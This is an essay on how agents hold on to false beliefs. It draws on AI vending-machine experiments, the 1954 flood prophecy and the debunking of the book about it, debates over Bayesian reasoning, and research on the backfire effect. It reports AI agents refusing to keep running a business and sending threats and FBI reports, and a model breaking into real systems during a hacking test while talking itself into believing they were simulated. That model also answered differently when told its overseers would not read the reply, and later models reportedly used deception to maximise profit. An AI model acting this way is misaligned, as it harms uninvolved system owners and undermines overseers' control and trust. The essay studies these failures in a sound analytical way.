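| 3. Inference | The system had broken down | No. A late delivery explained the errors, and it could have checked again later |
| 4. Belief | The business would fail after ten days without a sale | No. It had misread the rule about the daily fee |
| 5. Action | It looked for a support team and sent urgent emails to executives, none of whom existed | Yes, if collapse was close |
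| 6. Action | It announced that the business had closed | Partly. Closing a doomed business can save money, but an email didn't stop the fee |
| 7. Inference | Whoever was still taking $2 a day had no right to it | Yes, if the business had really closed |
| 8. Action | It wrote to the FBI about automated theft | Partly. A billing error was much more likely than a crime |
| 9. Action | It refused to go on running the business | Yes, if the business was closed and the FBI had its assets |

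The agent still had $476, enough to pay the fee for another 238 days, so the business was never in danger. In a later message, it listed $24 as stolen and $476 as under attack. These add up to the $500 it started with, so it had apparently counted every fee since the first day as theft, including those it owed before it closed the business.

Other models made the same mistake about deliveries but reacted differently. OpenAI's o3-mini looked for someone who could fix the problem, then failed to use its tools correctly and spent about 1,300 messages describing actions without taking them. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro thought it was down to its last few dollars when it had about half its money left. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its stock once, before the goods arrived, and concluded that the supplier had cheated it. It emailed him every day with threats of legal action, at first giving him 30 days to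 respond and eventually one second. It demanded $30,926.50, of which $272.50 was for the goods.

### A shopkeeper in a blue blazer

The real shop was a small refrigerator with some baskets and an iPad in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, ran it for about a month in 2025. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and talked to the customers, who were Anthropic staff. People from Andon Labs, which made Vending-Bench, did the physical work. Claudius's instructions described it as "a digital agent", but they also gave it a name, a home office and the title of owner.

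Its trouble began on the afternoon of 31 March.

| Step | What Claudius believed, inferred or did | Reasonable given what came before? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Belief | It had discussed restocking with Sarah at Andon Labs | No. There was no such person |
| 2. Action | When an Andon Labs employee pointed this out, it threatened to find another restocking service | Partly. Someone who really had spoken to Sarah would distrust the denial |
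| 3. Belief | It had gone to 742 Evergreen Terrace in person to sign the contract | No. This is the Simpsons' address, and its instructions said it was digital |
| 4. Inference | It could deliver orders in person, in a blue blazer and a red tie | Yes. Someone who can attend a signing can carry a parcel |
| 5. Action | When staff objected that it had no body, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team | Yes. Being told this would alarm anyone who remembered a trip to sign a contract |
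| 6. Belief | Security had told it that somebody had modified it to think it was a person, as an April Fool's joke | No. The date was right, but the meeting never took place |
| 7. Action | It passed this explanation on to staff and went back to work | Yes |

Claudius got back to the truth about itself through another false belief. The joke worked like an auxiliary hypothesis, because it let Claudius accept that it had no body without concluding that it had made everything up. Anthropic doesn't know what set off the episode or how Claudius recovered. Parts of the set-up were misleading. For instance, Claudius had been told that it was using email when it was using the messaging service Slack. But that does little to explain why it claimed to have visited a cartoon family's house.

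### How the doubts disappear

Most of the steps in the two tables look less strange than the final action. A chain of fairly sensible steps can still be unlikely to hold as a whole, because the probabilities multiply:

P(A₁ and A₂ and … and A₅) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ | A₁) × … × P(A₅ | A₁, …, A₄).

If each step has a probability of 0.9 given the ones before it, all five are true with a probability of 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. For ten steps the figure is 0.35, and for twenty it is 0.12. (The fifth conclusion might be true even if an earlier one is false, so its own probability is at least 0.59.)

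An agent that writes down each conclusion as settled discards the remaining doubt at every step, like the person who remembered each calm dog only as "dangerous", so it treats even its fifth conclusion as certain.

The rounding does the most damage when the agent gets evidence that should correct it. Suppose the agent is 90 per cent sure that it has closed its business, and thinks there's a 1 in 100 chance that somebody would go on charging the fee if it had. If the business is still open, the fee is certain to be charged. When the $2 disappears, the odds that the business is closed fall from 9 to 1 to 0.09 to 1, a credence of about 8 per cent. The agent should conclude that it never closed the business. But an agent that has rounded 90 per cent up to certainty can't draw this conclusion. The only explanation left is that somebody is taking money they have no right to, so the missing $2 raises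 its credence in that from 1 per cent to 100 per cent instead of correcting its first mistake.

Agents in Vending-Bench could also keep repeating in every new email that the business had collapsed after losing sight of the errors that first worried them, because they saw only the last 30,000 tokens of their history and any notes they chose to look up. But Backlund and Petersson found little sign that this memory limit caused the breakdowns. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the memory filled up and the day sales stopped was only 0.17. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its memory was full, and in a comparison using GPT-4o mini, agents with more memory did worse.

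### Taking one's own words as evidence

A language model reads its own earlier output along with the rest of the conversation. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains a problem this creates, using an example with two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens that box, and a model learns to predict what the expert will do. Somebody then asks the model to choose a box without telling it where the prize is. It gives each box a probability of one half and picks box 1 at random.

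If the expert had opened box 1, the model could correctly infer where the prize was:

P(prize in 1 | box 1 chosen) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1.

A model that applies the same formula to its own choice becomes certain that the prize is in box 1. It would have been just as certain about box 2 if it had picked that one. Ortega and colleagues call this a *self-delusion*. A choice is evidence of where the prize is only if whoever made it had information about the location, and the model had none. The model should treat its own action as an *intervention*, which means leaving it out when updating beliefs about what was already the case. Its credence then stays at one half until it opens the box, because an agent can learn only from the effects of its actions.

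This can go wrong even if the expert is right only nine times in ten. A model that mistakes its own first choice for the expert's reaches a credence of 0.9, or odds of 9 to 1, that the choice is right. If it then repeats the choice and counts that as a second expert opinion, the odds rise to 81 to 1, although it still hasn't looked in either box.

In the text that language models learn from, nearly everyone who promises to deliver an order in a blue blazer is a person, and most people who announce that their business has closed have closed it. If a model reads such a sentence in its own output and treats it like anyone else's writing, it will expect the rest of the story to match. This would explain how Claudius went from a slip on the afternoon of 31 March to presenting itself as a person in a blazer by the next morning, though nobody has shown that this is what happened. Ortega and colleagues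 add that the problem shrinks when the model can see what the expert would have known, but Claudius already had the relevant fact in its instructions.

Simpler tasks provide better evidence that models build on their own mistakes. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) describes questions that led ChatGPT and GPT-4 to give a wrong answer and then justify it with a false claim. When the researchers asked about those claims separately, ChatGPT recognised 67 per cent of its mistakes and GPT-4 recognised 87 per cent. So the models often produced a false claim that fit their earlier answer even though they had the information to avoid it.

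*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) measured how this builds up over a long task by varying the share of errors in a model's earlier turns and checking its accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the worse the model did, and this was true of larger models too. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), in its review of earlier work, reports that the effect disappears when a model reasons at length before answering. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not work that way, and as far as Anthropic's account shows, neither did Claudius, so the effect may apply to both.

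*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model is less likely to change its answer when it can see what it first chose. The researchers asked Google's Gemma 3 12B to choose between two possible latitudes for a city and recorded its confidence. They then let it answer again, sometimes with advice from an imaginary second model. In half the conditions the model could see its first answer, and in the other half the researchers hid it. The model changed its mind 32.5 per cent of the time when the answer was hidden and 13.1 per cent of the time when it was visible. Seeing the answer also raised the model's confidence by 0.21, although it gave the model no new information.

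The model wasn't just copying the visible answer, because in an easier task it usually corrected a wrong answer that the researchers had substituted for its own. The effect also disappeared when they told Gemma that the visible answer came from a different model. An agent that weighs evidence should give more weight to another model's answer than to its own, because only the other model's answer would be a second opinion.

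Kumaran and colleagues also found that Gemma gave too much weight to disagreement. When its first answer was hidden, advice against that answer changed its confidence about 2.6 times as much as it should have under Bayes' rule. Kumaran, Fleming, Markeeva and colleagues reported both tendencies across several models, in reasoning as well as factual tasks, in the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026. These findings suggest that a shopkeeping agent is most at risk when nobody disagrees with it. In Vending-Bench, an agent that stopped using its tools received only an automatic reminder to continue its mission, which did not indicate whether the business still existed.

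Some long tasks don't produce this pattern. A rational agent can't predict which way it will next change its mind, because if it could, it should already have made that change. *Martingale Score* (2025) uses this fact to measure *entrenchment*, a systematic tendency for updates to favour what the agent already thinks. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) applied this measure to models choosing which experiments to run, and ruled out entrenchment. The models mostly overwrote their starting beliefs at the first step. But those tasks supplied new data at every step, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet, after declaring its business dead, refused to use the tools that could have shown otherwise.

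### Later shopkeepers

Anthropic continued the office shop with newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5. The second *Project Vend* report (2025) says that weeks with a loss largely disappeared. Claudius now had customer records and a web browser, and could always see what it had paid for its stock. One of the most useful changes was making it check prices and delivery times with its research tools before it answered a request. A forced check like this catches a mistake before the agent builds on it.

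One false belief still led to another. During a vote on a name for a new AI chief executive, an employee called Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague claimed that their whole part of the organisation had voted for it, and Claudius believed this without evidence. The staff then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", and Claudius announced that Mihir himself had been elected chief executive. Anthropic had to step in and give the job to Seymour Cash, the AI it had planned to use.

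Cash was supposed to keep Claudius disciplined, but it ran on the same model. Cash approved requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. The two agents sometimes exchanged messages all night, congratulating each other on "eternal transcendence" and answering each message with a grander one. A second copy of a model is a poor check on the first if it is likely to make the same mistakes.

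Anthropic also let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* test the agents. Futurism reports that the newspaper's machine started with $1,000 and went broke after ordering a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish.

The simulated test also became harder. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the new version runs for a full simulated year and includes dishonest suppliers and delayed deliveries, so it now deliberately creates the problem that derailed the earlier models. Newer models cope much better. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports an average final balance of $11,182 for Claude Opus 5, competing against two other models. A high balance doesn't prove that an agent never believed anything strange during the run, and *AutoVend* (2026) warns that final results reveal little about why agents succeed or fail.

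### False belief, faulty inference or odd goal

The same bizarre action, such as emailing the FBI, can have at least three causes, and an observer may not be able to tell them apart from the action alone. The agent may have a false belief and act sensibly on it, choosing whatever would have the highest expected utility if the belief were true. It may have true beliefs and draw a bad conclusion from them. Or it may reason well from true beliefs towards a goal nobody expected it to have.

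To tell whether the cause was a false belief, a faulty inference or a different goal, someone would have to restart the agent from a saved point and change one thing at a time. If the agent goes back to selling drinks when shown that the delivery was only late, the cause was a false belief. If it accepts the facts but drops its plan to write to the FBI only when told that billing errors are more common than theft, the inference was faulty. If it accepts both points and writes to the FBI anyway, or finds a new reason to, it probably has a different goal. Neither Anthropic nor Backlund and Petersson report an experiment like this.

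In one run of Vending-Bench, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash decided that its business had failed and stopped doing anything useful for hundreds of messages. It began telling a story about itself as a listless agent, and in the story it checked its inbox. It noticed that an email about its order was dated after it had tried to stock the machine, and worked out that the goods had since arrived. It then had the machine stocked and made some sales. It evidently still had its goal, and correcting the belief was enough to make it act on that goal again.

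Claude 3.5 Sonnet's transcript fits a mixture of false belief and faulty inference. The model's actions before the FBI report can be explained by ordinary shopkeeper's goals, first rescuing the business and then protecting the money. But the false belief about the delivery explains only the first errors. A careful person with the same belief would have asked the supplier where the goods were. If Haiku's supplier really had kept the money, he would have had good reason to apologise, but no belief about him would make a one-second deadline sensible.

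Claudius is harder to classify. It made up the evidence for its false beliefs, so they weren't mistakes about anything it had observed. Staff told it the truth twice, and it became more agitated each time. That counts against a simple false belief, which a plain correction should have weakened. Anthropic describes Claudius as seeming to slip into playing the role of a real human, and someone playing a role doesn't stop just because another person objects. But its emails to security suggest that it did take in the objections.

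The later runs give a better example of behaviour that comes from a goal. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview used deception in pursuit of the highest balance, while Opus 4.8, which earned less, apparently didn't. Correcting a mistake about deliveries would not have made the first three honest, because their deception was a means to that goal.

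None of the three causes explains the end of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's run well. After refusing to continue, it answered the automatic reminders by imitating a federal crime database, then with a notice written as if from the laws of physics, declaring the business "metaphysically impossible". These messages didn't protect any money or follow from any belief about a vending machine. The model may simply have been continuing what it had already started.

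## The flood prophecy of 1954

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had lost $24 of imaginary money when it wrote to the FBI. Charles Laughead, a doctor at Michigan State University, had warned people that a flood would come on 21 December 1954, and by the time it failed to arrive he had lost his job. Someone who has lost that much for a belief has a reason to keep it that is unrelated to how probable it is.

The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined Laughead's group undercover. Their book *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) became the best-known account of a belief surviving its refutation. In *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (2025), the independent scholar Thomas Kelly used the psychologists' newly unsealed notes to argue that the book's main claims are false.

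### The story in the book

Dorothy Martin, a housewife in suburban Chicago, believed that beings from other planets wrote messages through her hand. According to the messages she wrote in 1954, a flood would devastate North America on 21 December, and flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand. Laughead sent the warning to editors and publishers, and a newspaper story about it led Festinger and his colleagues to the group.

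Most of what the members did made sense if the prophecy was true. They practised a password for boarding the saucers ("I left my hat at home"), prepared stamped envelopes as passports and removed all the metal from their clothes. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum adds in *Troubles with Bayesianism* (2018) that members quit their jobs and emptied their savings, which would make sense if they were about to leave the planet. However, the university forced Laughead out for promoting Martin's teachings too aggressively; he didn't resign.

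According to WWRN's *The Christmas the Aliens Didn’t Come*, the saucers were first due at four o'clock on 17 December. They didn't come then, or at several later appointed times. Early on 21 December, Martin wrote down what became known as the Christmas message: the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Members who had been turning reporters away now contacted the press themselves. Festinger and his colleagues concluded that committed believers who had each other's support kept their faith and tried harder to win converts.

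The Christmas message worked as an auxiliary hypothesis. It let members keep the core belief, that Martin was in touch with powerful beings, and give up the assumption that the beings' plans wouldn't change. Suppose a member had a credence of 0.95 in the core belief and 0.9 in that assumption. The simple formula used for Mercury's orbit fits well here, because anyone who thought Martin was wrong expected no flood. When no flood came, the member's credence in the core belief would fall to about 0.66. If the member's credence in the assumption had been 0.5, it would fall only to about 0.90.

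Neither member becomes more confident. To raise their confidence, a day without a flood would have to be more probable if Martin was right than if she was wrong, but if she was wrong it was already practically certain. So a member could reasonably keep some faith in Martin after the 21st, but could not reasonably gain any unless something else that night supported her.

### What the notes say about recruiting

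Festinger and his colleagues claimed that the prophecy's failure had increased recruiting, so they needed recruiting to have been rare beforehand. Their book says that Laughead sent his first announcement to more than fifty editors and publishers and that apparently none of them printed it. But Kelly found it in the September 1954 issue of the magazine *Roundhouse*, along with plans for a book of Martin's teachings. Martin's messages had told her since April to spread the news. She had also tried to convert local schoolchildren, and parents had objected.

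Some of Kelly's other examples are less clear. On 18 December Riecken noted that newspaper publicity had led to "a great deal of proselytizing", and notes from the next day describe Martin handing callers over to assistants. The first saucer had failed to appear by then, so the psychologists could count both as reactions to disappointment. Kelly objects that they moved the line between before and after the disappointment to suit their theory. They counted the hour or more Martin spent explaining the prophecy to a cemetery salesman in early December as part of a period of little recruiting, but treated her hour-and-a-half lecture to an airman on 18 December as a sign of new zeal.

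Kelly also found little sign that the faith lasted. An observer who visited on Christmas Day saw nobody leading the group or recruiting. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't expected a saucer to pick her up physically, and Laughead suggested that perhaps their spirits had been lifted instead. None of the 24 volumes of her later teachings defends or describes the prophecy. The book attributed the group's collapse to legal trouble, since Martin had fled to avoid a mental hospital and the Laugheads were fighting for custody of their children.

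We can't tell from Martin's later silence when she stopped believing. Kelly counts her remark to the magazine as a recantation, but it could also be another auxiliary hypothesis. If nobody was ever meant to leave physically, the saucers' failure to arrive is no evidence against her contact with aliens, which she went on claiming for decades.

### Evidence supplied by the observers

The observers gave members new reasons to believe. Elizabeth Williams, whom the psychologists paid to join the group, told the Laugheads about an invented dream in which a luminous man rescued her from a flood. Martin took the arrival of Williams and another observer as independent confirmation of the prophecy. Riecken became "Brother Henry", and members asked him for messages and prayers. He wrote that he could probably have taken over the movement.

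On the night of the 20th, Riecken mocked Martin's first attempt to explain the failure and left the house, and Laughead followed him. Riecken pretended to be losing his faith and asked for help. Laughead replied that he had given up almost everything and couldn't let himself doubt. Riecken then went back inside and announced that his doubts had gone. According to Festinger's notes, Martin brightened at once and started writing the Christmas message.

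Suppose the member whose credence had fallen to 0.66 thought Brother Henry's recovery was ten times more likely if the beings were real than if they were not. The member's credence would return to 0.95, and a ratio above ten would raise it higher than before. A member who reasoned correctly could therefore have ended the night with more faith, based on evidence Riecken had faked.

### How much of the account survives

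Kelly accepts that members held on to the belief for several days. At a hideout after Christmas, Martin still insisted that aliens had been hiding in the crowd on Christmas Eve. A follower called Edna in the book said in January that she was still writing to Martin for messages. Believers reinterpreted the failure within hours and sought out the press. But the notes contradict the claim that they had recruited little before the prophecy failed, and Kelly found no good evidence that anyone kept believing in it for long. Because Riecken had a part in the Christmas message, it is also weak evidence of how believers behave when psychologists don't intervene.

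Kelly sometimes overstates his case too. He writes that Riecken admitted he had "precipitated" the climactic events of the study, but in the passage Kelly quotes, Riecken was describing a scene in the house after he walked out. SocraticGadfly's *Did Leon Festinger commit some sort of research fraud?* (2025) quotes a news report that credits Kelly with exposing serious ethical breaches but says not everyone thinks he has overturned the study.

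Other groups have mostly behaved differently from the one in the book. Kelly cites a Baha'i group that lost members and enthusiasm after its predicted apocalypse failed to occur, and two studies in which failed predictions reduced recruiting among Jehovah's Witnesses. Mandelbaum cites a 1999 review by Lorne Dawson as showing that 12 of 13 such groups became more convinced and recruited harder. But according to Kelly, Dawson concluded only that many groups survive, and thought that Festinger and his colleagues had overemphasized recruiting. The survival figures are also doubtful, because researchers seldom study groups that fall apart right away.

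### Beliefs that would hurt to give up

In 1957 Festinger built a general theory around cases like Martin's. *Cognitive dissonance* is the discomfort a person feels when two of their beliefs, or a belief and an action, conflict. People try to reduce it by changing whichever belief or action is easiest to change, by adding beliefs that support one side, or by finding others who agree with them. Festinger described Martin's followers as 25 to 30 people who believed completely. *When Prophecy Fails*, published a year earlier, had counted 33 people at the meetings in East Lansing, Michigan, and called only eight of them heavily committed.

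The theory also has experimental support. Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, had students spend an hour on very dull tasks, then paid them $1 or $20 to tell the next person that the tasks were enjoyable. Students paid $1 later rated the tasks 1.35 on a scale from −5 to 5, while those paid $20 rated them −0.05. On Festinger's account, $20 was a good enough reason to lie, but the students paid $1 had no such excuse and eased the conflict by deciding that the tasks hadn't been so bad. Psychologists later narrowed the theory. According to a review quoted by Greenwald and Ronis (1978), dissonance changes people's minds only if they feel responsible for what they did. The narrower theory would still apply to Laughead, who had sent out the warnings himself.

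Mandelbaum gives the theory's measure of discomfort as

dissonance = (sum of the importance of conflicting beliefs) / (sum of the importance of supporting beliefs).

Suppose that for a member of Martin's group, the missing flood has an importance of 6 and conflicts with the faith, while the member's sacrifices support the faith. If the member gives up the faith, the sacrifices conflict with the member's new view and the missing flood supports it.

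| Importance of what the member gave up | Dissonance if the member keeps the faith | Dissonance if the member drops it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.33 |
| 12 | 0.5 | 2 |

The member who gave up little feels better after leaving, while the one who gave up a career feels better staying. New converts would add to the supporting side and make staying even easier. The numbers are invented, but the formula has no term for credence. Laughead's remarks to Riecken outside the house fit the formula well, because he talked about what he had lost and offered no evidence that the saucers would come.

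It fits the other explanation too. The people who gave up most for the prophecy were probably also the most confident of it beforehand, so Bayes' rule predicts that they would be the last to leave. Kim, Park and Young (2020), in *The Psychology of Motivated versus Rational Impression Updating*, describe the same difficulty in ordinary life. If you see a trusted friend take money from a tip jar, your opinion of her may stay the same because you reasonably infer that she is making change, or because you refuse to think about it. They suggest using brain scans to tell the two apart, because only somebody looking for an innocent explanation has to think about what the friend intended.

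### Mandelbaum's argument against Bayesian minds

Mandelbaum looked for behaviour that no choice of priors could explain. His argument has three premises:

1. If people revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, or by anything close to it, then accepting evidence against a claim never makes them more confident of that claim.
2. Some people do become more confident of a claim after accepting evidence against it.
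3. They do so because the process that revises their beliefs is working properly, and not because it has made a slip.

He concludes that people do not revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule, at least when those beliefs matter to their sense of who they are.

The word "accepting" is essential to the first premise. A reviewer suggested to Mandelbaum that a believer who hears an argument against God might become more confident, suspecting that nobody would bother with tricks to disprove God unless God were real. This is consistent with Bayes' rule, because the believer regards the argument as a trick. Mandelbaum answered that his cases involve people who think the evidence is genuine.

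Mandelbaum relies most heavily on an experiment that Daniel Batson published in 1975 to support the second premise. Participants read an invented article about newly discovered letters in which the New Testament's writers admitted knowing that Jesus was not the Son of God. Christians who believed the article reported *more* faith that Jesus was the Son of God than they had before reading it, while those who rejected it didn't change their view. Mandelbaum also cites August Petermann, a German geographer who thought that the sea around the North Pole was free of ice. After an expedition in 1875 met solid ice, Petermann campaigned for another. But his campaign doesn't show that he had become more confident, just as phoning reporters doesn't show that Martin's group had.

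Mandelbaum needs the third premise because a Bayesian can dismiss occasional errors as malfunctions, just as a calculator with a sticky key is still built to do arithmetic. He proposes that people have a *psychological immune system*, which adjusts their beliefs to protect their sense of themselves as good, clever and competent. Evidence against a belief is painful, and the more a person identifies with the belief, the stronger the reaction. On this view, W. V. Quine was wrong to place logic and mathematics among the beliefs people are least willing to give up. Most people would care little if told that mathematicians had found a world where arithmetic fails, but would argue fiercely if told that ethicists had found them deeply immoral.

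This premise is the least secure of the three. Mandelbaum says he is only describing a possibility that nobody has ruled out, not trying to prove the premise.

### The Bayesian reply

In *A New Foundation for Belief Updating?*, Haydar (2025) disputes the evidence for the second premise. Only twelve believers in Batson's experiment accepted the article, all of them from one youth programme for high-school girls in New Jersey, and nobody has meaningfully replicated the result. People also change their minds about things that matter to them far more often than an immune system should allow. In studies of organised public discussion, participants' opinions changed as they learned more. Strong partisans also gave more moderate answers about politics when researchers paid them small amounts for correct ones, so some apparently stubborn belief may be a show of loyalty.

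Haydar argues that even if belief really did strengthen, this would not refute a realistic Bayesian account. Nobody can weigh every relevant fact, so the mind must reason from a sample of the evidence it has stored. Haydar assumes that the mind is more likely to sample evidence that was useful before. Suppose a believer remembers 20 familiar facts, nearly all of them favourable, and adds one damaging article. If the believer draws five of the 21 items at random, the sample will omit the article 76 per cent of the time, and more often if familiar items are easier to recall. A believer may therefore sincerely accept the article but not consider it when judging the faith.

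This explains how someone can accept evidence and not be moved by it. It explains less well why their confidence would increase, unless they count the old facts again each time they come to mind. The same double counting turned a single growl into near certainty about a dog. Haydar concedes that no strictly Bayesian process would strengthen a belief in this way, and places the fault in the earlier step of selecting evidence. Mandelbaum could reply that selecting evidence is part of revising a belief. Haydar also admits that psychologists understand little about how the mind chooses its samples, so this explanation is almost as untested as the immune system.

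### How often contrary evidence strengthens a belief

Political scientists have tested the second premise on a much larger scale. In 2010 Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported a *backfire effect*: American conservatives who read a correction saying that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that they had been found. Graph Paper Diaries' *5 Things You Should Know About the “Backfire Effect”* reports that the sample was 130 college students, a quarter of them conservative, so the finding rested on about 33 people.

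Wood and Porter (2018), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, tested for the same effect on 52 issues in five experiments with more than 10,100 people. They showed participants misleading statements by politicians from both main American parties, with or without a factual correction. They deliberately included issues on which the parties were sharply divided, but no correction backfired. Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018) reports that corrections significantly improved the accuracy of liberals' beliefs on 85 per cent of the issues, moderates' on 96 per cent and conservatives' on 83 per cent.

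At an earlier stage, with 8,100 people and 36 topics, they had found one backfire, on the same question about Iraqi weapons. Poynter (2016) reports that it disappeared when they worded the correction more simply. The Logic of Science's *Is the "backfire effect" real?* (2026) lists more than a dozen studies, the latest from 2023, that found no consistent backfire. Nyhan and Reifler co-wrote several of them. When researchers have found the effect, it has appeared only in a subgroup of participants, and that subgroup has differed between studies.

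Few people build their lives around a politician's claim, so these experiments don't rule out Mandelbaum's mechanism for beliefs that matter that much. But he gives no way of identifying those beliefs before the evidence arrives, so a defender of the mechanism could explain almost any null result by saying the belief didn't matter enough.

Discomfort could also make people change their minds too little without making them more confident. To detect this, an experimenter would have to take people who began equally sure of a belief, vary how much they had given up for it, and then show them all the same evidence. Martin's group can't provide this comparison, because Laughead was among both its firmest believers and those with the most to lose.

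## Claude Mythos 5 on the real internet

In a method called *resampling*, researchers restart a language model from a chosen point in a recorded run, often after editing the evidence in front of it, and see what it does next. Nobody can do the same with Charles Laughead, sending him back to 1954 with his job restored to see whether he would then have given up the prophecy more easily. In 2026 Anthropic used resampling on Claude Mythos 5, a model that had harmed real computer systems while maintaining that they were simulated.

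### A simulation that was not sealed off

Anthropic tests a model's hacking skills before release with *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which the model must find a hidden piece of data, the flag, on a fictional company's computers. According to its instructions, Mythos 5 was in a simulation without internet access. But because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that had built the exercise, the model could reach the real internet. Over nearly 1,900 actions, it intruded on systems whose owners had nothing to do with the exercise.

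At the start, Mythos 5 had good reason to think that everything it encountered was simulated, because its instructions said so and the company was clearly fictional. Around its 80th action, it noticed that a website's defences against automated visitors seemed "like the REAL internet". One action later, it reasoned that if the internet was real, its plan would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then talked itself out of the idea that the internet was real.

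Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the model's two reasons for believing the systems were staged. It didn't recognise the organisations that vouched for the security of its connections, although they were genuine. It also took the year shown on the systems, 2026, as proof that they weren't real.

The date should have made it seem slightly more likely that the computer was real. Suppose a real computer in 2026 almost always shows the right year, while the builders of a simulation, who can choose any date, show the right year half the time. Seeing "2026" then roughly doubles the odds that the computer is real. Only a model that assumes the present is earlier would take the date as a sign of staging, which was Gemini 3's mistake. In later tests, Anthropic found a model stating this assumption in its reasoning, where it argued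 that security certificates on the real internet would date from 2025.

Later in the run, automated systems at outside companies reacted to Mythos 5's actions, and the model took them for scripted actors in the exercise. When it found many real web addresses, it concluded that this was "a very elaborate simulated-internet environment".

As with Gemini 3, no observation could count against a perfect simulation. But few people would copy many unrelated online services for a single exercise. Suppose the model started at odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation, and thought each further working service was 80 per cent as likely in a simulation as on the real internet. Twenty such services would multiply the odds by 0.8²⁰, or about 0.012, bringing them close to even.

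### Anthropic's two accounts

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic attributed the incident mainly to the false belief. It described this case and two others as closer to "a harness and operational failure" than to an alignment failure, meaning that people had set up the tests wrongly and the models had done roughly what the tests asked. It thought the models had "arguably reasonably" mistaken real systems for simulated ones. It added that Mythos 5 had still gone further than a model ideally would, whatever it believed.

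Six weeks later, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) largely withdrew this explanation. The company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the model's beliefs based only on what the model said. It now found *biased reasoning*, in which a model reads evidence selectively to favour a conclusion that justifies what it is doing, and *recklessness*, a tendency to keep working on a task even when this could cause harm.

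The July account implies that the belief drove the action: Mythos 5 saw no harm in continuing because it thought no real people were involved. The September account also allows the reverse, that the action sustained the belief the model professed. Mythos 5 had started on a plan and could justify continuing only if the internet was fake. The transcript would look much the same in either case, because a model's stated belief may differ from the belief that guides its actions.

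Experiments can help show whether the model's belief drove its action or the action sustained the belief. In the first case, the model's confidence should have followed the evidence, and lowering that confidence should have made it stop. In the second, new evidence should have changed its words more than its behaviour, and it should have grown surer that it was in a simulation as it became more committed to the plan.

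### One observation at a time

Anthropic's researchers first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognise the signs of a real environment. They showed fresh instances of the model the results of actions from the original run, one at a time and without the earlier context. The fresh instances judged 79 per cent of the results likely to have come from real systems. During the run itself, the model had clearly labelled its observations as signs of the real internet in only three cases, about 1 per cent. It described 72 per cent as part of the simulation and did not address the question in the other 27 per cent.

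So Mythos 5 had the knowledge to interpret what it saw. But this comparison can't show that it was looking for an excuse, because the fresh instances hadn't read the instructions that ruled out internet access, and a good simulation would look real. An exact Bayesian who starts out almost certain of being in a simulation may agree that an observation looks real and still correctly conclude that it probably isn't. Some of the difference may come from the method, since the researchers asked the fresh instances directly about a question the original model had mostly not considered.

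A strong starting belief explains what happened next less well. The researchers paused the recorded run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Just after it committed to the harmful plan, around the 70th action, it acknowledged this in about 88 per cent of answers. This fell to about 15 per cent by the 250th action and was close to zero when the plan took effect, around the 1,400th.

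Over that period the model mostly collected observations that its fresh copies recognised as real. An exact Bayesian could have stayed confident in the simulation, but should not have become so much more confident. That change is therefore some of the best evidence that the action sustained the belief. Like the shopkeeping agents, the model may have reread its own conclusions and counted them as evidence, so it need not have wanted to believe in the simulation.

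One detail supports this less flattering but more innocent explanation. When the record of a long run grows too long for the model to read, a summary replaces it. After the second replacement, the share of answers acknowledging real effects jumped from near zero to about 40 per cent, then settled at around 30 per cent, even though the model had learned nothing new about the internet. But the share had fallen after the first replacement, so removing old reasoning doesn't reliably restore the doubt.

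### Answers that depend on who is asking

Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 13 per cent of answers to an ordinary question, but in 27 per cent when the researchers described the question as a private note that the people running the test would not read. Its confidence that it was in a simulation shouldn't depend on who reads the answer. It also admitted harm slightly less often just after a dangerous action (13 per cent) than after other actions (17 per cent), though this difference could be chance. Anthropic considered neither effect large.

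When the model conceded some chance of real harm, the researchers asked why it was going ahead. In 56 per cent of these cases, it took back the concession and said the environment was certainly simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7 per cent.

In one exchange, Mythos 5 put the probability that its target was real at 5 per cent. The researchers reminded it that it had said it wouldn't take this step against a real target, and asked why it was proceeding. It replied that the 5 per cent estimate had been a "lazy hedge" and that the actual probability was 1 to 2 per cent or less.

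The size of that revision matters. With the same utilities as the walker on the ice, the model should go on only if the chance that the target is real is below about 2 per cent, so it should stop at 5 per cent and continue at 1 per cent. Between the two answers the model had received no evidence about the target, only a question about whether it ought to be doing this. (It also argued that the step it was taking was harmless in itself and that it would abort if it met a genuine-looking identity check, which is a better reason.)

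### Changing the evidence

The researchers then resampled the run from action 58, when Mythos 5 was still finding out what it could reach, and from action 67, when it was about to commit to the harmful plan. They edited the preceding output, or inserted a new one, to include clearer signs that the system was either real or simulated, such as genuine or fake security certificates. Then they let the model take five more turns.

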